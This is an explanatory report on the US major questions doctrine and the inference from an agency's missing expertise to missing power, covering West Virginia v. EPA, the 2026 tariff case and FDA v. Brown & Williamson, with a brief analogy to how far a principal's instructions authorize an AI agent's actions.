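# When an agency claims power outside its expertise: the legal test and its use for AI agents

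## Agencies, delegated power and the major questions doctrine

In American law, an agency is a government body that has only the powers a statute gives it. Examples are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law, but Congress lacks the time and technical knowledge to set every emission limit or approve every drug. It therefore passes statutes that create agencies or add to their duties, and that describe in fairly general words what the agencies may do. Lawyers call this transfer of power delegation. The rules an agency makes within its delegation bind companies and citizens, but people affected by a rule outside it can ask a court to set the rule aside as unlawful.

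Disputes about the limits of a delegation are common because legislators use broad words, so that agencies can meet unforeseen problems, and the statutes stay in force for decades. When a new problem arises, officials look through existing statutes for a phrase that will cover it. Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed several examples in the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)* (2022). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had authority to adopt measures necessary to prevent the spread of disease, and used it to suspend evictions across the country during the COVID-19 pandemic. An Attorney General who could revoke doctors' licences "inconsistent with the public interest" concluded that he could act against doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, even in a state that allowed it. The EPA read "air pollutant" in one provision to include greenhouse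 gases, which would have required millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, to get permits.

The Court rejected all three readings because it thought Congress was very unlikely to have given agencies so much power in such words. Still, none of the readings was absurd. A ban on evictions, for example, may well slow an epidemic.

### Who settles the meaning of an unclear statute

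For forty years, courts generally favoured the agencies. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges who found a statute unclear on the point in dispute accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even when they would have preferred another. Lawyers call this deference, and its defenders argued, among other things, that an agency's officials know their subject better than judges do. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a critic of the practice, wrote in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that it had favoured delegated power whenever Congress failed to speak clearly. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, and an agency's view can inform them but does not bind them.

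The major questions doctrine requires an agency claiming an extraordinary power to point to clear authorization from Congress. It developed as a limit on agencies while *Chevron*, which favored them, was still law. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency making an ordinary claim must persuade the judge that its reading of the statute is the better one, and an agency making an extraordinary claim may have to show more than that.

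### "Clear congressional authorization"

The Court gave the doctrine its name and its fullest statement in the dispute over EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015. A section of the Clean Air Act told EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for existing power plants and to set the emission limit that system could achieve. EPA had used the section only a handful of times since 1970, and had always taken "system" to mean equipment or working practices that made a plant run more cleanly. In the Clean Power Plan, it treated shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power as a "system". EPA projected that coal's share of national generation could fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. No existing coal plant could meet the new limits by burning coal more cleanly, so plant owners had to generate less, invest in cleaner plants or buy emission allowances.

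The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that EPA had no such power. Roberts did not deny that the agency's reading fit dictionary definitions, but he wrote that in an extraordinary case an agency needs "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" and must show "clear congressional authorization". His constitutional reason was that lawmaking belongs to Congress, so judges should be slow to find that Congress has delegated a large part of it. His practical reason was a judgement that legislators seldom remake an industry through vague words in a minor provision.

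A court applying the doctrine first decides whether the claim to power is extraordinary and, if so, looks for clear authorization. The first step matters because general words that would support an ordinary claim may not support an extraordinary one. The signs courts look for are the measure's cost and political weight, its novelty, its reliance on an obscure provision, the failure of bills that would have granted the same power, and a mismatch between the power and the agency's expertise. This report is about expertise mismatch, a gap between the power an agency claims and what it knows and was set up to do. In the EPA case, the court discussed it in one short passage about the agency's lack of experience with how the power grid is run.

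Justice Elena Kagan objected in a 2022 dissent that the majority had used its demand for clarity to cancel delegations that Congress really had made. Legislators often know too little about a technical subject to regulate it sensibly, she argued, and because they know this, they write broad words and leave the rest to agencies. On this view, Congress delegates to make use of agencies' expertise, and a judge who reads the words narrowly defeats that purpose.

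Gorsuch answered her at length in the tariff case. He argued that courts have long read grants of power strictly when the person holding the power claims something out of the ordinary. In one of his examples, an English decision of 1841, the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owners' credit without express authority, even to deal with a sudden emergency. He added that strict reading matters especially for Congress. A private employer whose representative oversteps can withdraw the authority for the future, but Congress has to pass a new statute, which a President who likes his new power can veto. The historical argument is weaker support for a strict constitutional rule than it looks, because, as Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out, the federal cases he cited can equally be read as attempts to work out what the legislature had meant.

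### The tariff case and the doctrine's present standing

*Learning Resources*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, concerned the President rather than an agency. The difference mattered little because the government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose peacetime tariffs, so the case depended on whether Congress had delegated that power to him. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the President to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump relied on those two words to impose duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10% on most Chinese goods, and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates repeatedly, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

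Six justices held the tariffs unlawful and three dissented. The reasoning all six shared was an ordinary reading of the statute. It lists nine verbs, none of which refers to tariffs or duties. The government could not name a statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it. When Congress has delegated tariff powers elsewhere, it has used words like "duty" and attached limits.

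Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. In that part, Roberts stressed that no President had used the statute for tariffs in its half century, and that the sums were enormous. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, while an earlier major questions case involved $430 billion of student debt. Roberts also refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergencies or foreign affairs.

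Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without relying on the major questions doctrine. The statute lists nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction, which she combined to get 99 permitted actions. Because 98 of them plainly have nothing to do with raising revenue, she reasoned, it would be strange if the remaining one did. Jackson also relied on committee reports, which described the statute as granting a power to freeze and control foreign property.

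The dissenters, Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted the doctrine but found that the statute satisfied it. President Nixon had defended a tariff under the same words in an older statute, and a lower court had upheld it shortly before Congress used the words again in 1977. Kavanaugh also thought it odd that a President could ban all imports from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. As an alternative ground, he would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs at all.

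The case adds little to the doctrine as precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that only the parts of Roberts's opinion with majority support are binding, and the part on major questions lacked it. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, a July 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ronald M. Levin judged that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". He saw nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that the Chief Justice would have decided any point differently without the doctrine, and he read Barrett's concurrence as a retreat. Levin does not expect the Court to abandon the doctrine openly, but he thinks it may matter less than it once seemed to.

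That forecast is plausible, but the vote count gives some reason for caution. The three dissenters also endorse the doctrine, and Kavanaugh calls himself a strong proponent of it, so six of the nine justices still accept it in some form. *West Virginia* remains good law. But the six do not agree on how the doctrine works, and this was already causing trouble in the lower courts. Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published a week after the decision, reports that those courts were already confused about when the doctrine applies and how it functions.

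Barrett and Gorsuch disagree about whether the major questions doctrine is a way of reading a statute in context or a separate rule requiring clear permission. In Barrett's example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thinks any sensible listener would know that the instruction did not go that far, and she treats the doctrine as the same kind of reading in context. Gorsuch replies that rollercoasters are fun, so the words do cover the trip. He would rule it out under a separate norm that people who act on delegated authority need clear permission for anything extraordinary. For Barrett, a mismatch between an agency's expertise and the power it claims is evidence of what Congress meant, which other evidence can outweigh. Under Gorsuch's approach,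 the mismatch can help to show that a clear statement is missing, and without one the agency loses even if its reading of the words is otherwise the natural one.

Expertise came up in the Supreme Court's tariff opinions, and it favoured the President. Kavanaugh listed a mismatch between a measure and an agency's mission and expertise as one of four factors that courts weigh, and his examples included the CDC's attempt to regulate housing. He found no mismatch in a President setting tariffs. Gorsuch agreed with him on that factor but still voted against the tariffs. He reasoned that the factors are not a checklist and that the Court has ruled against agencies acting within their own field when the power they claimed was new. Roberts did not weigh the President's expertise and remarked only that the Court itself had no special competence in economics or foreign affairs.

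A good match between the official and the power was therefore not enough. The case did not test how much a bad match counts against an agency. On that question, the doctrine's critics are closer to its supporters than their votes suggest. In her 2022 dissent, Kagan defended the Clean Power Plan partly by arguing that it lay in EPA's usual line of work, and she accepted that an eviction ban from a public health agency raises some doubt. She treated the fit between agency and power as part of ordinary interpretation. If Levin is right and the doctrine shrinks, courts could still consider expertise in this way.

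Levin wrote after the Court's term but discussed no later ruling on the doctrine. He reported that the President had reimposed some tariffs under other statutes and that opponents were also challenging those in court.

AI agents raise similar questions about how far an instruction reaches. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases, for a person or organization called its principal. The principal often describes the task in a few general words and, like the parent with the credit card, gives the agent far more access than the task requires. Someone then has to decide which of the agent's possible actions the principal authorized.

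## The inference from missing expertise to missing power

A court that reasons from expertise to power uses facts about an agency to work out what a statute means. The argument has three steps:

1. Legislators usually give a job to a body that is fit to do it.
2. This agency is not fit for this job.
3. The legislature therefore probably did not give this agency the job.

If an agency lacks expertise in a subject, Congress probably did not give it power over that subject. A judge can accept this inference and still think the agency's policy is a good one. Even thorough expertise does not establish that an agency has power, because Congress may have kept the decision for itself or given it to someone else.

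### Expertise in the Clean Power Plan case

The government defended the Clean Power Plan as a pollution rule with built-in limits. The statute required EPA to consider cost and energy needs, so the agency could not order a shift away from coal that was exorbitantly expensive or endangered the electricity supply. In the Supreme Court's 2022 decision, Roberts said these limits showed how much power EPA was claiming. To apply them, the agency would have to judge how fast power companies could move from coal to gas before the grid failed, and how high prices could rise before they became unreasonable. He saw little reason to think Congress had given EPA such decisions.

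Roberts took his evidence about expertise from EPA's own budget request for fiscal year 2016. In it, the agency asked for special funding and explained that projecting trends in the transmission, distribution and storage of electricity took "technical and policy expertise not traditionally needed in EPA regulatory development". Roberts treated this as an admission, then stated the general principle that Congress presumably does not leave policy judgments to an agency that has no comparative expertise in making them.

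The admission doesn't fully support the conclusion he drew from it. EPA was describing what its past rules had required, and did so in a request for money, which suggests that it meant to acquire the skill. Congress also enacted the section in 1970 and gave it its present form in 1990, so a budget document from 2015 is only indirect evidence of what legislators thought EPA could do.

Kagan argued that the Plan lay in EPA's usual line of work. Roberts replied that a measure can serve an agency's purpose and still lie outside its job. One of his examples was the eviction ban, which was a strange order for a public health agency to give. He also noted that nobody expects the Department of Homeland Security to change trade or foreign policy, even though doing so could reduce illegal immigration. Burning less coal would likewise spare workers from coal dust, but nobody would look to the Occupational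 Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, to decide how the country generates its electricity.

These examples show that a shared goal is not enough. If it were, almost any agency could claim almost any power, since most policies affect health, safety or the economy somehow. The examples are less convincing as a comparison with EPA. Kagan found the Plan's subject, targets and method all familiar. The Court had already held that carbon dioxide was within EPA's field, and EPA had regulated coal and gas plants for decades. State regulators and power companies had long shifted generation from dirtier to cleaner plants to meet environmental goals. On her account, shifting generation was as much a part of pollution control as the goal it served, whereas foreign policy is not part of border enforcement in that way.

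She also thought that the majority misunderstood the electricity market. Grid operators buy from the cheapest generators first. If EPA orders coal plants to install carbon capture equipment, the plants' costs rise and they sell less power, so even a conventional rule changes the national energy mix. Roberts answered that there is an obvious difference between a rule that happens to reduce coal's share of the market and a rule that begins by deciding what that share should be. He was right about the difference, but an agency that must consider energy needs whenever it sets a limit under this section has to know something about the grid in either case.

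Expertise was also only one of Roberts's grounds. He said Congress was very unlikely to have left coal's future share of electricity generation to an agency's discretion, because legislators would want to make such basic tradeoffs themselves. That reasoning would apply even to an agency staffed entirely by grid engineers, so the decision does not show whether EPA would have lost for lack of expertise alone.

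### From reading a regulation to holding a power

Roberts took his principle about comparative expertise from a part of *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court. The justices had to decide whether judges should accept an agency's reading of its own regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write, when those regulations are unclear. Regulations often leave some cases in doubt. One of Kagan's examples was the airport security ban on liquids and gels, which may or may not cover olive tapenade.

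Kagan reasoned that judges should often defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, because Congress would generally want them to. An agency that wrote a rule may remember what it was for. It can also investigate facts, consult the people affected and draw on long experience with similar problems, and it answers to the President, who answers to voters. But the presumption that Congress would want deference weakens when the dispute is far from the agency's ordinary duties or falls within another agency's authority. The judge then reads the regulation without deferring, and gives the agency's view weight only as far as it is persuasive.

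Roberts took the words about an agency with "no comparative expertise" and the words "Congress presumably would not" from a sentence in *Kisor*. He added the references to "making certain policy judgments" and to tasking an agency with them. These additions turned a remark about who should interpret an unclear regulation into one about whether an agency has a power at all.

Under *Kisor*, an agency outside its field loses judicial deference to its reading of its own rule, but the rule stays in force and the agency's reading may still be the best one. In the EPA case, by contrast, lack of expertise counted towards a finding that the agency had no authority to make the rule.

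The word "comparative" also changes its meaning. Ray (2023) explains that deference doctrines are based on a comparison between agencies and courts, in which judges defer because expertise is supposed to make an agency's interpretation better than theirs. The Court has therefore withheld deference from agencies that had no expertise, had the wrong kind or had failed to apply what they had. A judge who finds that an agency knows no more than he does has good reason to interpret the text himself. But nobody in the EPA case proposed that judges should choose the country's energy sources. Kagan compared EPA with other agencies and concluded that none had a better claim to the necessary knowledge. Roberts did not say whom he was comparing EPA with. His next argument suggests that he meant Congress, but legislators know less about power grids than EPA does.

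Roberts objected when Kagan borrowed in this way from *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), where the Court had said that Congress entrusted EPA with weighing environmental benefits against energy needs and economic disruption. He said the Court had been deciding whether federal judges should set emission limits under the general law of nuisance, and had not considered how EPA might use its own power. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to his quotation from *Kisor*, which also concerned a choice between an agency and the courts.

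*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the assisted suicide case, gives him better support because the justices did have to decide whether the Attorney General held a power. According to the Supreme Court's later summaries in its EPA opinions, the Court doubted that Congress would have left a "quintessentially medical" judgment to an official without medical expertise. The mismatch was plain, because the country's chief law officer was deciding what counts as proper medical practice. But the Court also relied on provisions that set out in detail the limited circumstances in which the Attorney General could cancel a doctor's registration.

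### How far a mismatch should move a judge

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see what the inference depends on. The figures below are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose that a judge has read the statute and thinks it twice as likely as not that Congress granted the disputed power. The odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The judge then learns that the agency lacks the relevant expertise. Suppose further that agencies lack it in 10% of the cases where Congress did grant the power they claim, and in 50% of the cases where it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies each side of the odds by the matching figure:

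(2 × 0.1) : (1 × 0.5) = 0.2 : 0.5 = 2 : 5

The probability that Congress granted the power falls from 67% to about 29% (2/7), so the agency is now clearly losing a case it was winning on the text.

Now suppose that Congress often gives agencies work that they have to learn. Agencies then lack expertise in 40% of the cases where they really hold the power, and the calculation becomes:

(2 × 0.4) : (1 × 0.5) = 0.8 : 0.5 = 8 : 5

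The probability that the agency has the power is now about 62%, only slightly lower than before the judge heard about its expertise. With the other figures unchanged, the probability falls below 50% only if the first figure is under 25%. So the strength of the inference depends on how often legislators assign work to agencies that do not yet know how to do it. None of the opinions in the EPA case includes a count of such assignments.

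The calculation also assumes that the mismatch is new evidence, but it often overlaps with evidence the judge has already counted. An agency that has never used a power will usually have little experience with the work it involves. Roberts counted against EPA both that it had never before based a limit under this section on shifting generation and that it was unfamiliar with the grid. The second fact follows partly from the first, so a judge who gives full weight to both counts some of the same evidence twice.

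### Do legislators match jobs to expertise?

Agencies can hire people and consult outsiders, so their expertise at any moment is a poor guide to what they can manage. This is an obvious difficulty with the argument's first step. The Clean Power Plan is an example. EPA asked for money to study the grid, and it set a target for the whole industry. The Plan never took effect, but the industry met the target anyway, mostly by the kind of shifting that EPA had proposed. Kagan used this history to show that the Plan was modest. The history also suggests that EPA had not overestimated what the power system could bear, although it isn't evidence of what Congress expected of the agency decades earlier.

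A defender of the inference can reply that hiring takes time and money, and that legislators would rather use an agency that already has the staff. The reply is good where such an agency exists, and *Kisor* allows for this situation when it mentions disputes that fall within another agency's authority. The inference should therefore be stronger when a court can name a better qualified body. Roberts did not name one when he discussed EPA's expertise.

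Agencies also tend to develop expertise after they are assigned a task. Congress must give a new agency work before it has any track record, and it may require even an established agency to keep learning. Kagan read the Clean Air Act this way. In her view, the legislators who told EPA to find the "best" system knew that the best system would change, and they expected the agency to keep up.

The answer is that Congress normally shows in the text when it wants an agency to take up unfamiliar work, by naming the subject or listing what the agency must consider. On this view, the inference applies only to powers that an agency finds in general words, where a reader has little else to go on. That restriction is sensible, but it helps EPA somewhat, because the section on power plants at least tells the agency expressly to consider energy requirements, the subject that Roberts considered foreign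 to it.

Legislators may also choose an agency for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as whether they trust the person in charge. Gluck and Bressman (2013) open *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, their study of how Congress drafts laws, by imagining a judge who hears from insiders that an agency's head has a bad reputation in Congress. They ask whether she should take this into account. Such facts could explain why Congress gave a job to a less expert body, and judges seldom learn about them.

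### What judges know about expertise

Judges are generalists. *Deference to Agency Expertise in Statutory Interpretation*, a law review article, cites a federal appeals court's 1999 remark that its members do not sit as referees for an economics journal. Kagan was sharper in the EPA case, writing that the Supreme Court has no idea how to address climate change. The usual response, which Gorsuch gave in his concurrence, is that the judges were deciding only who may set climate policy, which is a legal question.

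The response is correct but incomplete. The second step of the argument requires a judge to decide what a job involves and whether an agency can do it, which may itself be a technical question. Roberts and Kagan disagreed about EPA's expertise partly because they disagreed about whether ordinary pollution rules already control the energy mix. A judge who knows little about electricity markets would have difficulty telling which of them was right.

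Courts also use the word "expertise" loosely. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, distinguishes an agency's knowledge of what its statute was meant to do, its skill in making policy, and its scientific and technical competence, and finds that courts often blend them. Nachmany (2024) argues that courts applying *Chevron* deferred to agencies because of their scientific knowledge and political judgment, which were irrelevant to what a statute means.

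His criticism is persuasive when an agency asks a court to accept its reading of the law, because a chemist has no special insight into a legislator's choice of words. The criticism is weaker against the inference from missing expertise, which treats an agency's knowledge as evidence of whom Congress would have chosen. Scientific skill can explain why Congress gave a scientific job to one body rather than another, even if that skill is useless for reading a statute. Courts also should not assume that agencies know little about their own statutes. *Working with Statutes*, a study of how agencies use the laws that empower them, disputes the claim in *Loper Bright* that agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. It reports that interpreting statutes so that they work in practice is central to what agencies do.

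Experts may also not be the ones making the agency decisions that reach the Supreme Court. *Nostalgia for Agency Expertise*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, is sympathetic to deferring to expert agencies but says that deference can no longer be seriously defended when an agency acts on a politically prominent matter. It criticizes Kagan's dissent on this ground. Some of the record supports this view. The head of EPA told a Senate committee that the planned rule was less about pollution control than about investment opportunities for the states, and the White House promised an aggressive transformation of the energy industry. If politics drives such rules, an agency's expertise is a weaker argument for them, but its lack of expertise is also a weaker argument against them, since Congress may have wanted a politically accountable official to make the choice.

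### What congressional drafters said

The claim that legislators match jobs to expertise is about how people in Congress behave. Gluck and Bressman put related questions to congressional staff rather than elected members, because staff draft the bills. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they interviewed 137 staff, nearly all of them lawyers, from 26 committees and both chambers' professional drafting offices. The sample was split about evenly between the House and the Senate, between the parties, and between majority and minority staff. Each person answered the same 171 questions and could add explanations.

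Some of the questions concerned the gaps that drafters mean agencies to fill. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent scholarship, 99% of respondents included the details of carrying out a statute, and 93% included matters within an agency's expertise. Fewer than 40% included major questions, and more than 60% said that Congress does not intend to delegate major policy questions.

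The 93% figure supports the idea that drafters have expertise in mind when they leave things open, but it does not show that they withhold power where expertise is missing. Drafters who nearly always leave decisions to expert agencies may still sometimes leave them to agencies without that expertise. The figures on major questions concern how important a decision is, not who understands it, and a sizeable minority of drafters did intend to delegate such questions. So the survey lends the inference some support, but it does not measure the share of real grants that go to agencies without the relevant expertise, which was the number that mattered most in the illustration.

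Manning (2015) found the survey illuminating but thought it did not resolve older doubts about treating a legislature as having intentions. Hundreds of members vote for a bill for different reasons, and their staff's drafting habits may not reveal any shared view on a point that nobody considered. Interviews with staff in 2011 are also uncertain evidence about a statute from 1970. These doubts apply equally to the inference, because a judge who says that Congress "presumably would not" assign a job is also guessing at a collective intention. The inference is easier to defend as a rule of ordinary communication, since readers assume that general instructions to a specialist concern the specialty.

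### Evidence of meaning or a reason to demand clarity

A court can use a mismatch between an agency's expertise and the power it claims in more than one way. Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) trace four uses of major questions reasoning in the Supreme Court's decisions. The Court has used it to reinforce an ordinary reading of a statute, to decide whether an agency's interpretation is reasonable, to avoid deferring to the agency, as in *King v. Burwell* (2015), and to replace ordinary interpretation with a demand for clear authorization. For an agency acting outside its field, the first and last uses differ most.

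If the mismatch is evidence of meaning, the judge weighs it with everything else and adopts the more probable reading. In the second version of the illustration, the agency wins because 62% is better than even. If the mismatch triggers a clear-statement rule, the judge requires much more. Suppose "clear" means 90% probable, another invented figure. The agency now loses at 62%, and would have lost at the original 67% too. The mismatch barely changed the estimate, but it decided the case by raising the standard. A judge who also uses the mismatch to find the authorization unclear counts it against the agency twice.

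The opinions in the EPA case differ on which of these uses is right. In the Supreme Court's majority opinion, Roberts discussed the agency's lack of expertise while explaining why the case was extraordinary, before he demanded clear authorization. The lack of expertise was therefore one of several signs of an extraordinary claim that led him to make that demand.

Gorsuch's concurrence, joined by Alito, treats a mismatch between the challenged action and the agency's assigned mission and expertise as a clue to whether Congress has spoken clearly enough. The other clues are the provision's place in the statute, the statute's age and focus, and the agency's past interpretations. He does not list expertise among the signs that a question is major, though he says that list may be incomplete. Those signs are great political significance, control over a large part of the economy or billions of dollars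 in private spending, and intrusion into state matters. He denies that a court must find a mismatch to rule against an agency. One of his examples is an 1897 decision against a commission that regulated railroads and claimed the power to set railroad rates.

His placement is a little odd. If Congress had written that EPA may fix coal's share of national electricity production, the agency's inexperience would not make those words any less clear. A mismatch can affect how a judge reads general language, but it is hard to see how it helps once the judge has decided to require specific language.

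Kagan treated missing expertise as evidence of missing power, but gave it a limited role. She accepted that Congress does not usually let agencies decide significant issues on which they have no particular expertise, and that a claim far outside an agency's usual work gives courts reason to doubt it. She put the Attorney General's attempt to regulate medicine and the eviction ban in that category. But in her account of the earlier cases, this doubt was never enough by itself, and each time the agency's reading also clashed with the rest of the statute. To require permits for greenhouse gases, for example, EPA would have had to change numerical thresholds that Congress had written into the Act. She found no such clash in the Clean Power Plan and noted that the majority did not claim one. Under her method, even if EPA had been acting outside its field, a court would have needed further evidence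 from the statute to rule against it.

The survey fits her approach better than the majority's. Gluck and Bressman report that drafters generally did not know the major questions doctrine as a legal rule, but said the assumption behind it matched how they worked. Most did not know about or use clear-statement rules. If drafters do not realize that courts expect especially plain words, leaving such words out is poor evidence that they meant to withhold a power.

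Gorsuch can accept that finding, because his reason for demanding clarity is constitutional and does not depend on drafters' habits. He wants elected legislators, not unelected officials, to make important choices. Expertise matters very little to that concern, which applies just as much to officials who understand the subject perfectly. A mismatch is relevant mainly to a court that is trying to find out what Congress meant, and such a court should weigh it against the text and the rest of the statute.

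## When an agency's tools do not fit the object: FDA v. Brown and Williamson

An agency can understand a subject thoroughly and still be a poor choice to regulate it if its legal powers do not suit that subject. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was in this position when it tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the agency had no authority over tobacco as companies ordinarily sold it. The majority did not suggest that the FDA knew too little about nicotine.

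### What the FDA claimed

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 lets the FDA regulate drugs and medical devices. It defines "drug" broadly to include any article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A device is, roughly, an instrument or similar article with the same purpose.

The FDA made three findings to bring cigarettes under the Act. First, nicotine affects the body by causing addiction, calming and stimulating smokers, and controlling their weight. Second, manufacturers intended these effects, since anyone in the business could foresee them, most customers smoked to get them, and company research showed that the makers designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine. Third, a cigarette combines a drug with a device that delivers it. The FDA believed it could regulate such a combination under its device powers, which were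 more flexible than its drug powers. One device power allowed it to restrict the sale of a device when there could not otherwise be "reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness".

The rule targeted smoking by minors. The FDA had found that 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before 18, and it reasoned that people who did not start young would seldom start at all. The rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check photo identification for buyers under 27, and allowed vending machines only in places closed to minors. Most print advertisements had to be plain black-and-white text. Companies could no longer advertise outdoors within 1,000 feet of a school or public playground, put brand names on T-shirts, or use them to sponsor sports events. The rule still let adults buy cigarettes, and this became the agency's main legal difficulty.

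Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA in North Carolina. The trial judge accepted that the agency had authority over tobacco and upheld its rules on sales and labels, but not its rules on advertising. The appeals court then held that the agency had no authority over tobacco.

### How the majority reasoned

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, assumed for the sake of argument that the makers intended nicotine's effects. She then asked what would follow if cigarettes were devices under the Act.

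A product that the FDA regulates must be safe and effective for its intended use to stay on the market. The FDA had shown at length that tobacco was not safe, and blamed it for more than 400,000 deaths a year. O'Connor reasoned that the Act would turn that finding into a ban in two ways. First, the Act prohibits the sale of "misbranded" devices, which include any device that is dangerous when used as its label suggests or that lacks adequate directions for safe use, and no directions could make smoking safe. Second, the FDA would eventually have to put cigarettes in the strictest class of devices, which need its approval, and it could not approve a product without reasonable assurance of safety. In 1972, the agency's own commissioner had told Congress that tobacco would have to come off the market if it were within the FDA's jurisdiction.

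But Congress had decided that cigarettes would stay on sale. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, which put warnings on packets, took cigarette advertisements off radio and television, and gave states a financial reason to outlaw sales to minors. Congress had also declared a policy of protecting commerce as far as it could while still informing consumers about the risks. All of this presupposed a legal market. If cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them, which Congress had ruled out. O'Connor concluded that cigarettes were outside the Act because they "simply do not fit".

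The FDA had tried to avoid this result through its reading of the word "safe". It conceded that tobacco was unsafe in the ordinary sense, but argued that it could also consider the effects of taking cigarettes off the market. Addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal, doctors might be unable to treat them all, and a black market would probably sell something worse. O'Connor replied that the Act required the FDA to weigh a product's benefits against its risks to the people who use it, which is different from asking whether a ban would do more harm than good. A highly toxic cancer drug can pass this test because some patients gain more from it than they lose. Cigarettes failed it because the FDA itself had found them an unsafe way to get any of nicotine's effects.

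The text supports her on this point. Under the provision on device safety, the agency must weigh any probable health benefit "from the use of the device" against the risk of injury from that use. Justice Stephen Breyer quoted the provision in his dissent but left those words out.

O'Connor's second argument was historical. The FDA and its predecessor had maintained since 1914 that they had no authority over tobacco unless sellers made health claims for it, and officials repeated this to Congress for decades. Congress passed its tobacco statutes knowing the agency's position. When a court ruled in the 1970s that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes as a hazardous substance, Congress promptly took that power away. O'Connor inferred from these statutes that Congress had adopted the FDA's own view of its limits. She said she was not relying on Congress's rejection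 of several bills that would have given the FDA authority over tobacco.

Justice O'Connor turned to the size of the FDA's claim only at the end of her opinion. The agency claimed power over an industry that made up a significant part of the American economy, including the power to ban its products, and she was confident that Congress would not have delegated such a decision "in so cryptic a fashion". This short passage became an important source for the major questions doctrine, but in the case itself it reinforced a conclusion she had already drawn from the statutes.

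### Good knowledge, unsuitable powers

The FDA knew the pharmacology of nicotine well. It had traced how the blood carries nicotine to the brain, where it binds to receptors, alters mood and stimulates the release of dopamine. It already regulated other products that sedate, stimulate or reduce weight. In the government's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, Solicitor General Seth Waxman pointed out that the companies were not contesting the findings about nicotine before the Supreme Court.

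O'Connor did not contest the findings about tobacco's dangers either, and her argument depended on their being true. The more thoroughly the FDA used its expertise to prove that cigarettes were dangerous, the more clearly the Act required a ban, and the weaker the agency's claim to regulate them became.

This mismatch differs from the one Roberts found in the EPA case. An agency that lacks knowledge can hire specialists, but only Congress can give it a legal power it lacks. Judges can also assess a poor fit between an agency's powers and what it wants to regulate more easily than a gap in its experience, because they can compare the provisions of two statutes without forming a view on pharmacology. For both reasons, a poor fit is usually better evidence of what Congress meant.

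The mismatch is good evidence, however, only if the agency has to use the unsuitable power. Restrictions on sales to children suited cigarettes well enough. The mismatch came mostly from the ban that O'Connor thought the Act would then require. If the FDA could decline to ban cigarettes, most of the mismatch would disappear.

### Breyer's answer

Breyer began with the Act's words and purpose. Nicotine fell within the literal definition of a drug, and he noted that the majority did not deny this. The Act was meant to protect public health, and tobacco killed more Americans each year than AIDS, car accidents, alcohol, homicides, illegal drugs, suicides and fires combined. In the 1930s, the drafters had deliberately made the definition broad enough to cover products that treated no disease, such as slimming aids. Breyer agreed that the definition needed some limit, or it might cover thermal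 pajamas. But he found one in the Act's reference to chemical action within the body, and nicotine met that test.

Breyer then argued that the FDA had a choice of remedies. Under the section on banned devices, the agency "may" start proceedings to ban a dangerous device, so it may also decide not to. The strictest class is for devices that no lesser regulation can make reasonably safe. Breyer thought the least dangerous option available was reasonably safe by definition. He compared it to a good football helmet, which gives a player reasonable protection even though the game is still dangerous.

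He also asked readers to imagine a mildly addictive sleeping pill that turns out to harm some of its users. If the FDA banned it overnight, many of them might turn to something worse on the black market, whereas a warning might move them gradually to a safer product. It would be perverse, he argued, to read a health statute as requiring the more harmful response. He illustrated the point with invented figures for a group of 1,000 people:

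| Policy | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| No regulation of smoking | 4 |
| A ban, with a black market | 2 |
| Regulated sale | 1 |

On these figures, a statute that compelled a ban would double the number of deaths compared with regulated sale.

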